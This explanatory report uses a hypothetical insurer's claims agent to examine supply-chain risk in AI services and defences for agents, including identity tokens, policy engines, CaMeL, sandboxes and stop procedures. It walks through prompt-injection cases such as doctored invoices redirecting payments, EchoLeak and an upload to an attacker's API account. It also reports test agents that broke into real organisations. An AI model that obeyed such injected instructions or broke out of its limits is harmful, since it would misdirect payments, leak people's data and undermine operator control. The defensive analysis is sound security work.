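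The 1% is only an illustration, and real components are seldom independent. If all 40 failed together or not at all, the chance of any failure would be 1%, but that failure would affect all of them. Components that share a maintainer or a build service fall between full independence and failing together. The harm also depends on where the compromise occurs, since malware in the payment connector is worse than malware in a charting library on an isolated machine.

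Suppose 100 insurers each rely on one model supplier, and each supplier has a 1% chance of failing in a year. The insurers could each use a different supplier or all share one.

| | 100 separate suppliers | One shared supplier |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number of insurers affected | 1 | 1 |
| Chance that none is affected | 37% | 99% |
| Chance that ten or more are affected | About 1 in 13 million | 1% |
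| Chance that all 100 are affected | Practically zero | 1% |

Each insurer faces the same 1% risk either way, so it has little reason to avoid a popular supplier. It may even be safer with one. If the shared supplier's better security cut the risk to 0.2%, the expected number of affected insurers would fall from 1 to 0.2, although a failure would still affect all 100 at once. A simultaneous failure is also harder to recover from, because every customer then needs the same substitute and the same specialists at once.

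In its Generative AI Profile, NIST uses the term "algorithmic monoculture" for repeated use of the same model in important decisions, such as hiring and lending, which makes correlated failures more likely. NIST suggests that organisations consider a special risk level for monoculture (GV-1.3-005). A deployer can do this for its own products, but it can't see how many of its competitors depend on the same model.

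The market for hosted models is concentrated. Menlo Ventures, an investment firm with a stake in Anthropic, estimated in December 2025 that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google together received 88% of companies' spending on language-model APIs. Their market shares will have changed since. A few cloud companies also host much of the software around the models. Synergy Research Group estimated that Amazon, Microsoft and Google had more than 60% of the world market for cloud infrastructure in 2025.

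Models from different developers can make the same mistakes. Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 language models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies. An insurer that used a second model to check the first model's reading of an invoice would therefore catch fewer errors than if the two failed independently.

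### Losing a model overnight

On Friday 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to its newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The order also covered foreign nationals inside the United States (Kahn, 2026). Anthropic disabled both models for all customers late that evening. Access to Fable 5 returned on 1 July (Bove, 2026), 19 days after the shutdown.

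Customers who had done nothing wrong lost the models without notice. Buying access through a different cloud service would not have helped, because the order applied to the models themselves. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, argues that the industry could not reasonably have expected this use of export controls by the government. That may be true, but a deployer can plan for losing a model without predicting the cause. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advised companies to consider whether they need controls to establish the nationality of the people using their AI. Such controls might let a customer keep a service running for some of its staff under a narrower order.

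OpenAI, Anthropic's main competitor, also came under government pressure that month and confirmed on 26 June that it would at first offer its new GPT-5.6 models only to vetted organisations, according to the risk-intelligence company RANE (2026). Existing customers kept access to OpenAI's older models, which could still have served as a fallback. But a deployer that had planned to move from Fable 5 to GPT-5.6 would have had to wait, unless it was one of the vetted organisations.

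A single technical failure can also affect competing suppliers at once. On 18 November 2025, an oversized configuration file crashed software at Cloudflare, a company that routes and protects traffic for many websites. Many people could not reach ChatGPT or Claude for about three hours.

A hidden link of this kind greatly reduces the value of a second supplier. If the insurer's main model is unavailable 1% of the time, it is down for about 88 hours a year. With an equally reliable and fully independent fallback, both would be down at the same time for about 53 minutes a year. But if a fifth of the main model's downtime has causes that also disable the fallback, the insurer would lose both for about 18 hours a year. It would gain more by finding and removing the shared causes than by adding a third supplier with the same weakness.

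A supplier's insolvency takes longer to unfold than an outage, but the loss of service may be permanent. Builder.ai, a London company that built and hosted apps for other businesses, announced in May 2025 that it was entering insolvency proceedings after a lender had taken most of its cash. Customers of an insolvent supplier need copies of their code and data that they can use without its help. If the insurer rented the model that produced the numbers stored in the claims agent's retrieval database, it would need the original policy documents as well as a copy of the database, so that it could index the documents again with another model.

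### When the model changes and the name stays the same

A supplier can keep a model available and still change what the customer gets. RANE (2026) noted that when Fable 5 returned in July, Anthropic announced that the model would fall back to the older Opus 4.8 for some routine tasks, including coding and debugging. Within days, some users complained that Fable 5 had become worse, although complaints don't measure how much a model has changed.

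Other changes surprise even the supplier. In September 2025 Anthropic published an account of three infrastructure bugs that had intermittently lowered the quality of Claude's answers since August. One bug sent some requests to servers configured for a different kind of work, and in the worst hour it affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. Anthropic's tests had not shown the degradation users were reporting. Many suppliers let customers pin a dated version of a model, which protects them against a planned replacement but would not have helped here, because the weights were unchanged and the fault lay in the systems running them.

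A fallback model can cause the same trouble if the deployer has never tested it. Under GV-6.2-006, organisations have policies for testing their fallback technologies and managing their risks. The insurer can switch the claims agent to another model by changing one setting in the gateway, but the new model may make different mistakes with invoices or follow an injected instruction that the old one ignored. It may also process customers' medical details in a country where the insurer has no permission to send them.

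The insurer could test the fallback by running it on 300 past claims, with payments switched off and some doctored invoices added. Even if the model approves no wrong payments in those 300 tests, its true error rate could still be about 1%, or four wrong payments a day for an insurer with 400 daily claims. A sensible response is to give the fallback a lower payment limit until it has handled more real claims. The insurer also needs to repeat the test whenever either model changes, and to check that the second supplier would accept its full volume on a day when many other customers are switching too.

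NIST acknowledges that a fallback may include manual processing. This is often the best choice for payments, but only if staff are still available to do it. At 15 minutes each, 400 claims take 100 hours, so the insurer would need at least 14 trained staff to process them in a day. If it had moved those staff to other jobs after launching the agent, it would be unable to carry out its planned manual fallback.

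### Who knows and who pays

The company best placed to prevent a failure often loses little from it. A gateway operator can protect the keys it stores much better than its customers can. If thieves take the keys, the insurer pays for the stolen model use, and the people whose emails passed through the gateway lose their privacy. The operator may lose customers, but a small increase in its security spending mostly protects other people from financial loss.

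Information is spread just as unevenly. The operator can see a strange login on its servers, and the model host can see an unusual pattern of requests. The insurer might notice nothing until the monthly bill arrives, and the claimant whose medical report leaked may never find out. Each depends on a company further up the chain to report the problem, but that company has reasons to wait. Its first findings may be wrong, its lawyers will want to limit what it admits, and an early warning could alarm customers who turn out to be unaffected.

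An incident at Mixpanel, an analytics company that OpenAI used on its API website, illustrates the delay. Mixpanel discovered an intruder on 9 November 2025. It told OpenAI that it was investigating, but did not supply the affected data until 25 November. The data included names and email addresses of some API customers. OpenAI told the public the next day and stopped using Mixpanel. No prompts, passwords or API keys leaked, so the delay probably did little harm. If keys had been stolen, 16 days would have been far too long. The attacker behind LiteLLM's malicious version 1.107.0, for example, was testing stolen logins within hours of its release.

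### What contracts promise

Contracts could make up for some of this by requiring the supplier to give notice and pay for damage, but the supplier usually writes them. In *Navigating AI Vendor Contracts and the Future of Law*, written for Stanford's CodeX centre, Olga Mack (2025) reported an analysis by TermScout, a company that rates contracts, which found that 88% of AI vendors capped their own liability, while only 38% capped the customer's. Only 17% promised to comply with all applicable laws, compared with 36% of ordinary online software vendors. TermScout sells contract data, and its sample may not match the suppliers that a particular insurer would use.

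In 2025 the standard business terms of OpenAI and Anthropic limited liability, with some exceptions, to roughly what the customer had paid in the previous 12 months. An insurer that spent £60,000 a year on either company's model and lost £400,000 through wrong payments could recover at most £60,000. It would first have to show that the supplier had broken the contract, which is difficult when the terms don't promise correct answers.

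Suppliers give longer notice of planned changes. Anthropic's published policy in 2025 was to give at least 60 days' notice before retiring a publicly released model. A government order can override such a promise, as one did in June 2026, and contracts commonly excuse a supplier that stops a service to obey the law.

Three of NIST's suggested actions deal most directly with these problems. A small deployer can carry out some parts of them without the supplier's consent.

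| Action | What NIST suggests | What a small buyer can usually get |
|---|---|---|
| GV-6.1-004 | Contracts that cover security, quality, ownership, usage rights and content provenance | A choice between standard plans, with business plans often giving better data terms |
| GV-6.2-003 | Response plans for third-party AI, with a named owner and regular rehearsals | Nearly all of it, though the supplier may not join the rehearsal |
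| GV-6.2-007 | Clear liability for incidents and model changes, notice of serious incidents, and agreed response times | Status alerts and a support plan, but seldom a higher liability cap |

GV-6.2-007 is also unclear where it advises organisations to "avoid arbitrary or capricious termination" of critical services. NIST does not state whether the danger is a supplier cutting off a customer or a customer dropping a supplier too hastily. A buyer mainly needs protection from being cut off, so the most useful clause for the insurer would give it time to move its data and switch models before the service ends.

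A small buyer has more control over what it gives a supplier than over the terms of the contract. It can send less data, limit payments, keep a second supplier ready, and buy insurance for losses above the supplier's liability cap. It also has rights that the law gives every customer. Under European and British data protection law, a supplier that processes personal data for a customer must report a breach of that data to the customer without undue delay. The customer then generally has 72 hours to notify the regulator, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. These rules don't cover the theft of an API key if no personal data is exposed.

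Regulation may also strengthen a buyer's negotiating position. Since January 2025, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act has required most insurers and banks to include certain terms in contracts with technology suppliers, including help during incidents. For critical functions, they also need audit rights and an exit plan. A model supplier that refuses those terms cannot sell to any of these firms for such functions, so small insurers benefit from the bargaining power of large ones.

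### European duties along the value chain

The EU's AI Act assigns most duties to the "provider" of an AI system, meaning whoever develops it, or has it developed, and offers or uses it under their own name. Its strictest rules apply to high-risk systems, such as those that set prices for life or health insurance. The insurer is both the provider and the deployer of its claims agent, but household claims are not on the high-risk list, so the high-risk duties do not apply to it.

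Article 25 covers cases in which a system passes to another company or is given a new purpose. If the insurer adapted a general chatbot to price health insurance, it would become the provider of a high-risk system, with the duties of that role. The chatbot's original provider would have to cooperate and supply the necessary information, unless it had clearly ruled out high-risk uses. Article 25 also requires providers of high-risk systems to have written agreements on information and technical access with their suppliers of tools and components. It exempts most free and open-source components from this requirement, but not general-purpose models.

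Article 53 applies to the developers of general-purpose models, a category that includes most foundation models. They must give the companies that build on a model enough documentation to understand its capabilities and limitations. They must also publish a summary of the training data. Developers of open-source models are exempt from the documentation duty unless the model is powerful enough to count as a systemic risk.

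The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the rules for high-risk systems, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The duty to report security incidents in products comes from a separate law, the Cyber Resilience Act.

| Duty | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Documentation for companies that build on a general-purpose model (AI Act, Article 53) | 2 August 2025, or 2 August 2027 for models already on the market by then |
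| Transfer of the provider's role, and written agreements with suppliers (AI Act, Article 25) | 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as health insurance pricing, 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products |
| Reports of exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents (Cyber Resilience Act, Article 14) | 11 September 2026 |

Under the Cyber Resilience Act, a manufacturer must warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product, and send a fuller notification within 72 hours. A final report is due within 14 days of a fix becoming available. For a severe incident, the first two deadlines are the same, but the final report is due within a month of the fuller notification. The manufacturer must also inform affected users, though the law sets no fixed deadline for this. If the insurer installed its payment connector as a commercial software product,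 the connector's maker would have these duties. A model that the insurer uses only through an API is generally a service, which this law does not cover.

In *Mind the Gap*, postgraduate researchers Osmond and Jego (2026) argue that the AI Act's separation of provider and deployer doesn't work for agents. In their example, a deployer changes what an open-weight model can do by adding software that lets it act repeatedly and connecting it to a live database. They find no clear framework in the Act for deciding who is then liable. Article 25 partly answers this by moving the provider's duties to a company that changes a system's purpose to a high-risk one. Their objection is stronger for the household claims agent. Most of the danger comes from giving it a payment tool, but the high-risk duties depend on its purpose, so a new permission alone doesn't trigger them.

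Neither law specifies who must compensate the insurer. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must apply to products sold from 9 December 2026, treats software as a product and makes it easier for injured people to claim compensation. It covers physical and psychological injury, damaged property and destroyed personal data, so a company that has paid a fraudster still has to rely on its contract.

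### Voluntary rules in the United States

The United States has fewer AI-specific duties at federal level. President Trump's executive order of June 2026 created a voluntary framework for the government to review frontier models before release. The order did not make licensing compulsory, and Just Security, a law and policy journal, argues that it could not lawfully have done so without a basis in existing law or a new act of Congress. Existing law already allowed export controls, and the government used them that same month. The left-leaning Center for American Progress calls the framework voluntary "in name only" in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. The Cato Institute, which usually disagrees with the Center, calls the framework "a licensing system in disguise".

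Some incident reporting is compulsory. Every US state has a law on breaches of personal data, and a California law that took effect in January 2026 requires the largest developers to report critical safety incidents to the state. Federal law calls for operators of critical infrastructure to report serious cyber incidents to CISA within 72 hours. Congress passed that law in 2022, but the detailed rules were still pending in September 2026, as Poireault (2026) reported in *US: Critical Infrastructure Braces for New Cyber Reporting Rules*.

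The case for voluntary standards is that practitioners can revise them as the technology changes. The American Enterprise Institute argues that standards shaped by experience adapt better than government licensing and are less likely to protect established companies from new competitors. The EU's postponement of its rules for high-risk AI systems by more than a year gives this argument some support, since companies had been preparing for the original dates.

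Supporters of compulsory rules point to what companies leave out of voluntary reports. After a series of incidents involving developers' own agents, Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, a legal research institute, said that voluntary reports had "proven insufficient" and called for mandatory reporting with powers to investigate. Suppliers will voluntarily report too few incidents because they bear the embarrassment of disclosure while others get most of the benefit, and small customers can't correct this by negotiating.

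AEI mainly argues against requiring permission before a release. That objection applies much less to a duty to report incidents afterwards, which neither delays products nor dictates how to build them. The strongest combination would be compulsory notice to affected customers and voluntary standards for technical details that soon go out of date. Events in June 2026 also showed that a lightly regulated market can be unpredictable. Deployers can prepare more easily for a published deadline in 2027 than for an order issued on a Friday evening.

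### Responding to someone else's incident

Few organisations have updated their incident plans for AI, according to Hengesbaugh (2026), in *Thought for the week*, an opinion article by a lawyer at Baker McKenzie that gives no figures. An ordinary plan assumes that the affected organisation can examine its own machines. After a break-in at the gateway operator, the insurer would have only its own logs and whatever the operator chose to disclose. It could still act on its own:

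1. Put the named owner in charge, record when the warning arrived, and stop automatic payments.
2. List the keys, data and permissions that the gateway could reach.
3. Revoke the keys at the model companies that issued them, then confirm that the old ones no longer work.
4. Save its own logs and ask the operator in writing to preserve the relevant ones, since either company may delete them on a schedule.
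5. Compare every payment since the earliest possible date of the break-in with the original invoice.
6. Decide whom to notify, starting with any regulator whose deadline is already running.
7. Resume through the tested fallback, or through the gateway once someone has independently checked the repair.

The insurer should replace its keys without waiting for the operator to confirm that they leaked. An unnecessary replacement takes an hour or two of work, while a stolen key can do far more damage.

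Some of the people harmed have no contract with anyone in the chain. The builder who wrote the repair invoice may have included bank details without knowing that an AI agent would read them. Within about a month in 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each disclosed that prototype agents had broken into real organisations during tests. *Four AI Agent Incidents Inspire Action Plan to Prepare for Autonomous Attacks* describes agents that uploaded malicious packages to a public repository, used fake identities and took credentials. Hugging Face, one of the victims, later briefed 650 corporate security chiefs on its response.

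In October 2026, the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA addressed such cases in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*. Its ten voluntary practices are mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents, although they may also apply to deployers. They concern "control incidents", in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the operator's limits. The agencies count a prompt injection as an instruction, so if the claims agent made a wrong payment only because of a fraudster's doctored invoice, the insurer would treat it as an ordinary security incident, not a control incident.

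Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, argues that the guidance leaves victims dangerously exposed. The agencies do recommend channels for affected third parties to report incidents, and one of the ten practices is to coordinate with affected parties. But because the practices are voluntary, an organisation that finds a stranger's agent in its systems gains no right to see the agent's logs, learn what it copied or recover the cost of the clean-up.

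The insurer has the same gap if only policyholders can report problems to it. It could publish a contact address for everyone else and decide in advance who will tell the builder if his bank details leak.

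## Limiting what an agent can reach and do

A contact address helps the builder only after the claims agent has leaked his bank details. The insurer can also assume from the start that somebody will eventually mislead the model, and strictly limit what the agent can reach and do. Ordinary software outside the model enforces these limits, so an instruction hidden in an invoice cannot rewrite them.

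### The confused deputy

In 1988 the programmer Norm Hardy described a fault in a compiler on a machine that many customers shared. The compiler had permission to write to a system directory because it kept usage statistics there, and the same directory held the billing file. Customers could tell the compiler where to save its debugging output. One of them gave the name of the billing file, and the compiler overwrote it.

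The customer had no right to change that file, but the compiler did, and the operating system checked only the compiler's rights. Hardy called such a program a confused deputy because it holds authority from one party, takes instructions from another, and doesn't track which authority belongs to which request. His remedy was for each request to carry its own authority. The compiler would then have used the customer's rights to save the debugging output and its own rights to save the statistics.

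The claims agent is also a deputy, because its authority comes from the insurer while much of its input comes from strangers. Hardy's compiler received the file name in a known place, where a programmer could have added a check. But an instruction to a language model can appear anywhere in the text and in any words, so checking the model's tool calls is more reliable than checking its input.

### The Binance theft

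On 29 October 2026, hackers began moving about $6.3 billion out of Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. The FBI blamed a North Korean group, and North Korea rejected the accusation. *Fake Interview of Software Engineer Led to Binance Mega-Heist* (Muncaster, 2026) summarises Binance's investigation.

In September a fake recruiter persuaded a software engineer to download a job "assignment" onto a work computer. It contained malware that gave the attacker control of the computer. On 20 October the attacker used that computer to access one of Binance's internal AI tools, then used the tool to compromise the machines of two engineers who worked on the company's wallets. One machine held a token with permission to deploy containers (packaged programs that run separately from others on the same server). Nine days later, working from the other engineer's machine, the attacker used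 the token to deploy a container and started the theft.

Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, said in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* that the only new element was the victim's AI tool. Every other step was familiar, including an "over-broad deployment permission", and none needed a model. Neither article describes the tool's rights or how the attacker directed it. The attacker may have misled a model with text or used the tool as the engineer would have. Either way, the tool let whoever controlled one engineer's computer reach two others.

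The wallets fit Hardy's description more closely. Binance's *Security Incident Update*, published the day after the theft began, reported no evidence that any wallet's private key had leaked. The attacker got into a service container and submitted withdrawals from there. Binance's systems then moved the money with Binance's authority, so the attacker did not need to steal the keys.

### Giving the agent its own identity

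The quickest way to set up an agent is to give it an employee's login, but the agent can then do everything the employee can, and every log records its actions as the employee's. The OpenID Foundation (2026), a standards body for online identity, calls this practice the most pressing security threat to agent systems today, though that ranking is based on expert judgement rather than measurement.

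An August 2026 post, NIST's *Back to the Future*, recommends giving each agent its own identifier, credentials and permissions, linked to the person or system that operates it. The agent then receives authority for one task at a time:

1. A claims handler logs in and assigns a claim to the agent.
2. The insurer's login server checks the handler's identity and, separately, the agent's own credential.
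3. The server issues a token. It states that this agent is acting for this handler on this claim, and may read one policy and request one payment.
4. The payment service accepts the token only if the server issued it for that service and it has not expired.
5. After ten minutes the token stops working.

Much of this is possible with OAuth 2.0, the standard behind most "allow this app to access your account" screens. NIST also points to extensions to the standard. Rich Authorization Requests let a token specify details such as the amount of a payment, where older tokens might only grant access to a broad category such as "payments". Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession ties a token to a private key, so someone who steals only the token can't use it.

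At Binance, the attacker stole one engineer's token and used it from a colleague's machine. Proof-of-possession could have prevented that if the matching key had been stored in hardware that the attacker could not copy. But the attacker had also compromised the first engineer's machine and might still have been able to use the token there. Shortening the token's lifetime would have had the same weakness, because an attacker can keep requesting new tokens from a compromised machine.

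The Coalition for Secure AI (2026) goes further and proposes linking an agent's identity to the signature of its current code and model, and checking that link at each critical operation. This would reveal whether someone had altered the agent. The insurer could do this for its own code and settings, but not for a hosted model.

None of these measures detects a misled agent. If a fraudster's invoice redirects the claims agent, the agent's token is still genuine. Narrow tokens limit the damage to one claim and one payment, but they require replacing older services that accept only a permanent, full-access key. Someone must also know in advance what the agent will need. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask how to establish least privilege when an agent's actions "might not be fully predictable" in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a NIST draft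 that sought public comment on a planned project. The insurer can list the actions needed for household claims in an afternoon, but nobody can list them for a general office assistant, so it is tempting to give the assistant every permission.

### Checking every tool call

Ordinary software can check a model's tool call before the call runs. The software sends the call to a policy engine, a separate program that applies written rules to the agent's identity, the requested action and the relevant records. The software then enforces the engine's decision. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, call rules that apply at the moment of action "action control", as distinct from access control, which governs the data a program can reach.

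The insurer's rules for payments might be:

```
allow issue_payment if
    the token names this claim, and the claim is open
    the amount is within the policy's remaining cover
    the amount is £2,000 or less
    the payee's account was on file before the claim arrived
otherwise hold the payment for a person
```

The last condition stops a hidden instruction from sending money to a new account, however convincing the instruction is, because the engine takes the account from the insurer's records. If the engine relied on the agent to report whether the account was already on file, an attacker could bypass the check by misleading the agent.

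The rules also have to cover sequences of calls. Suppose the agent may update a customer's bank details and may pay customers whose details are on file. Each call is legitimate, but together they would let a fraudster add an account and then receive money in it. The condition about when the claim arrived prevents this, but a developer who wrote the rules for each tool separately could easily have left it out.

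A policy engine can't verify whether a pipe really burst, so a false claim that meets every condition will pass. It also can't stop a compromised connector from changing the payee after the check. The rules also delay legitimate but unusual claims. A customer who has just changed banks, or a builder the insurer has never paid before, would have to wait for a person to review the claim.

### Keeping private data, untrusted text and a way out apart

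An attacker can steal data through an agent only if the agent reads text the attacker can influence, has access to private data, and can send information out. Simon Willison named this combination the "lethal trifecta" in June 2025. Removing any one of the three prevents this kind of theft, even if the model follows every instruction it reads.

Meta's "Agents Rule of Two", published that October, broadened the idea to include harmful actions. Under the rule, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

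- it processes untrustworthy inputs
- it has access to sensitive systems or private data
- it can change things or communicate externally

An agent that needs all three should not work unsupervised. A person, or some other reliable check, has to approve what it does.

The rule is easy to remember and to apply at the design stage, but an agent with only two of the properties can still cause harm. Willison pointed out that an agent that reads untrusted text and can change things may do damage without seeing any private data, for example by deleting files. Meta then changed the label on such combinations in its diagram from "safe" to "lower risk". Designers can also easily overlook a way for data to leave the system. In the EchoLeak attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, data left through an image address in the answer.

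The claims agent has all three properties, and losing any one would make it much less useful. If it couldn't read emails, staff would have to type in each claim. If it couldn't see policies, it couldn't decide what the insurer owed. Without its payment tool, it could only draft recommendations, which is a reasonable product but saves less work.

Starting a new session helps only if the untrusted text isn't carried into it. If the first session reads the email and passes a free-text summary to the second, the summary can contain an injected instruction. Passing only an amount, a date and a cause chosen from a fixed list gives an attacker very little room to insert one.

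### Planning before reading

CaMeL applies this separation to tasks that need all three properties. Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues at Google, Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich described it in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). CaMeL uses two models and an interpreter, a program that runs code one step at a time.

The first model sees the user's request and the list of tools, but none of the untrusted text. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python. When that program needs information from an email or a document, the interpreter passes the text to the second, "quarantined" model. This model has no tools and must return its answer in a specified format. For a household claim, the program might look like this in simplified form:

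```
email  = read_email(claim)
facts  = quarantined_model(email, return = [amount, cause])
policy = get_policy(claim)

if facts.cause in policy.covered_causes:
    issue_payment(policy.bank_account, facts.amount)
```

The interpreter labels every value with its source and with who may receive it. A value calculated from others inherits their labels. Here `facts.amount` carries the label of the customer's email, while `policy.bank_account` carries the label of the insurer's records. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks these labels against security policies written in ordinary code. A payment policy might require the account to come from the insurer's records and a person to approve any amount that comes from an email. If a call breaks the policy, the interpreter blocks it or asks the user.

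CaMeL guarantees that untrusted text can't add a step to the program, and that a value can't reach a tool if the policy forbids it. This holds even if an attacker completely controls the quarantined model. The guarantee depends on the interpreter working correctly, the policies covering the right cases, and the original request being trustworthy. Nasr and colleagues used adaptive attacks to defeat most of the 12 defences they tested, but they did not test CaMeL. Rewording an injection would do little to help an attacker, since CaMeL's protection doesn't rely on a model recognising the injection.

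CaMeL's guarantee does not cover false values. A hidden instruction could make the quarantined model report £1,900 when the invoice says £900, or write a misleading summary for an employee. The attacker may also influence which branch of the program runs, since the stated cause decides whether the payment happens. In CaMeL's stricter mode, everything inside such a branch inherits the label of the condition, which catches more attacks but sends more calls to a person. Some private information can still leak indirectly, for instance if the number of times the program contacts a server depends on a secret value and an outsider can count them.

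On AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, banking, travel and messaging tasks, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks with its guarantee in place, compared with 84% for an undefended system. CaMeL also used nearly three times as many tokens on a typical task. It struggles when the plan depends on what the agent reads, as in "do whatever is on the list Anna sent me". The first model doesn't have access to the list, so it can't plan the steps. The request also requires the agent to follow instructions in Anna's message, so no design could carry it out freely and still ignore those instructions.

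The claims agent rarely faces this problem because almost every claim follows the same steps. A programmer could write the program once and use only the quarantined model, which would be cheaper and easier to test. CaMeL's first model is more valuable for an assistant whose tasks vary.

Several later systems make different trade-offs. FIDES, from Microsoft researchers, also labels data, but lets the planning model see a hidden value when the task requires it. It then treats the plan as influenced by that value and restricts the available actions. Progent, from researchers led by the University of California, Berkeley, checks each tool call against rules written for the task. It is simpler to add to an existing agent, but it doesn't track values from source to destination.

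The separation reduces performance more for agents that operate a computer through its screen, because their next step usually depends on what the screen shows. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), by Hanna Foerster and colleagues, describes a planner that writes every possible branch of a plan in advance. On a test of desktop tasks, the planner kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models. An attacker could not add steps to the plan, but could still alter a page so that the agent took the wrong branch.

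### Sandboxes, network limits and spending limits

A sandbox is an environment that restricts the files, programs and network connections available to software running inside it. A container is a common, fairly lightweight sandbox that shares the host's kernel, the core of its operating system. A micro virtual machine, one of the defences that Mostafavi lists for agents, has its own kernel, so it is harder for an attacker to break out of.

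| Limit | Prevents | Still allows | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | Malicious code reading or damaging files elsewhere | Misuse of any data and tokens inside the sandbox | Tasks fail if they need a missing file or program |
| Network allow-list, a list of approved destinations | Connections to an attacker's own server | Theft through an approved service | No open-ended web research |
| Spending limit | Losses above the limit | Repeated payments below it | Large or unusually numerous payments have to wait |

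Segal recommends running unvetted code on a disposable virtual machine and says this "removes the entire attack" that starts with a fake job assignment, but it does so only if the machine holds no company credentials and can't reach the company's network. The same condition applies to isolating agents. NIST warns against running an agent on a laptop under an employee's own account, because the agent then gets access to the employee's files and logins. For agents that must run locally, NIST suggests a tightly controlled container.

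An allow-list should specify more than the destination. In October 2025 Johann Rehberger showed that an injected instruction could make Anthropic's Claude upload a user's files through Anthropic's own API, which the default network settings allowed. The instruction supplied the attacker's API key, so the files went to the attacker's account. Blocking the upload would require checking which account the request belonged to.

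Spending limits need similar care. If the insurer pays 400 claims a day at an average of £450, it normally spends £180,000 a day. A daily cap of £220,000 would leave £40,000 for a fraudster on an average day, or 20 payments at the £2,000 limit. Limiting each new payee to one payment a week would force the fraudster to use 20 bank accounts to take it all. The software also has to reserve money before each payment, or several copies of the agent running at the same time could each spend the same remaining £2,000.

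### When to ask a person

A person reviewing an agent's requests can notice problems that no rule covers, such as a builder's invoice for a job that makes no sense. People can also approve requests without reading them, and they learn to do this when an agent asks too often. NIST compares this with attacks in which criminals send a victim so many login prompts that the victim finally accepts one.

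NIST argues this by analogy. Figures from real use suggest the same thing but are hard to interpret. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that Claude Code users approved 93% of permission requests. In February 2026, it had reported that new users automatically approved every request in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in over 40%. Neither figure proves carelessness, since most requests were probably harmless, and experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. A better test would add harmful requests to people's normal work and count how many they approved.

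Stronger evidence comes from web browsers. In a 2013 study of more than 25 million security warnings, Devdatta Akhawe and Adrienne Porter Felt found that users clicked through 70% of Chrome's warnings about a site's security certificate, but only 33% of Firefox's. The two browsers had different users, which may explain part of the gap. Still, a difference that large suggests that a warning's design and frequency affect whether people heed it.

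Human approval works best when it is rare and the reviewer can check what they are approving. If an insurer's staff spent three minutes on each of 400 daily claims, they would need 20 hours. Reviewing only the 40 that involve new payees or high amounts would take two hours. The approval screen should show the payee, the amount and the original invoice, taken directly from the insurer's systems. A summary written by the agent is unsuitable because an attacker who controls the agent's actions can probably control its summary too.

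Other controls can reduce the number of approval requests. Anthropic found that sandboxing cut permission prompts by 84% in its own use of Claude Code, because the agent no longer had to ask about actions that could not cause harm outside the sandbox. NIST also mentions the option of having a person approve a "flight plan" for the whole task at the start. The agent must then stop if it needs to leave the plan, because otherwise the approval does little to limit its actions.

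NIST also warns about requests from agents to users. The Model Context Protocol lets agents ask users for more information partway through a task, and a misled agent could use this feature to ask for a password. The protocol's documentation says not to use the feature for sensitive information.

### Records and a way to stop

When a payment goes wrong, the insurer needs to know what the agent had read and whose authority it used. For each tool call, a useful log would record:

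- the agent's identity and the person it was acting for
- the documents and tool results in the prompt, with their hashes
- the model version, as far as the insurer knows it
- the proposed call, the policy decision and any human approval
- the result, including the bank's own reference

The agent should not be able to edit this log, so a separate service has to write it.

Logs help staff find wrong payments and decide which customers to tell, but they don't prevent the first wrong payment. They also create a new store of medical and bank account details, so the insurer has to restrict access and delete old entries. Storing hashes in the main log and the documents elsewhere reduces the exposure, but the hashes are of little use once someone has deleted the documents.

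Stopping a system can be harder than detecting the problem. According to AsiaOne's *Binance hackers used fake job interview in $8b attack* (2026; the headline figure is in Singapore dollars), Binance received an internal alert about large transfers and moved to suspend withdrawals, but this did not stop all the unauthorised transfers. The company had to create new procedures for revoking authorisations while the theft was under way. The last unauthorised transfer came nearly four hours after the first.

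The thieves took 233 million units of the cryptocurrency XRP in the first four minutes. A manual shutdown is unlikely to work that quickly. An automatic limit on transfers could have reduced the early losses, and a rehearsed procedure for revoking authorisations might have prevented many of the later ones.

To stop the claims agent, the insurer should block its identity at the policy engine, revoke its tokens, cancel queued payments and disable scheduled tasks. Closing the chat window or stopping the model is not enough, because payments may already be in a queue and another copy of the agent may be running. Some services accept a token until it expires without checking with the issuer that it is still valid. If tokens last ten minutes, such a service could accept payments for up to ten minutes after revocation, unless the policy engine also blocks them.

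A test of the stop procedure should end with an attempted one-penny payment, which the system should refuse. False alarms will delay honest claims, so staff may hesitate to stop the agent. It helps to decide beforehand who can stop it without asking a manager.

People also have to report their suspicions early. Segal notes that an employee who downloads malware during a job interview has a personal reason to say nothing, and suggests that companies promise in advance not to punish anyone who reports it. He has no information that this affected Binance.

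### Several agents

The insurer might split the claims agent into three. An intake agent reads emails, a coverage agent consults the policy, and a payment agent sends the money. Each agent would appear to satisfy Meta's Rule of Two, but text can move between them.

| Agent | Untrusted text | Private data | Can change things or send data out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intake | Yes, directly | No | No |
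| Coverage | Possibly, in the intake agent's message | Yes | No |
| Payment | Possibly, in the coverage agent's message | Yes | Yes |

If the agents exchange free text, the payment agent could have all three properties. The insurer therefore has to apply the rule to the whole system or restrict the messages to fixed fields.

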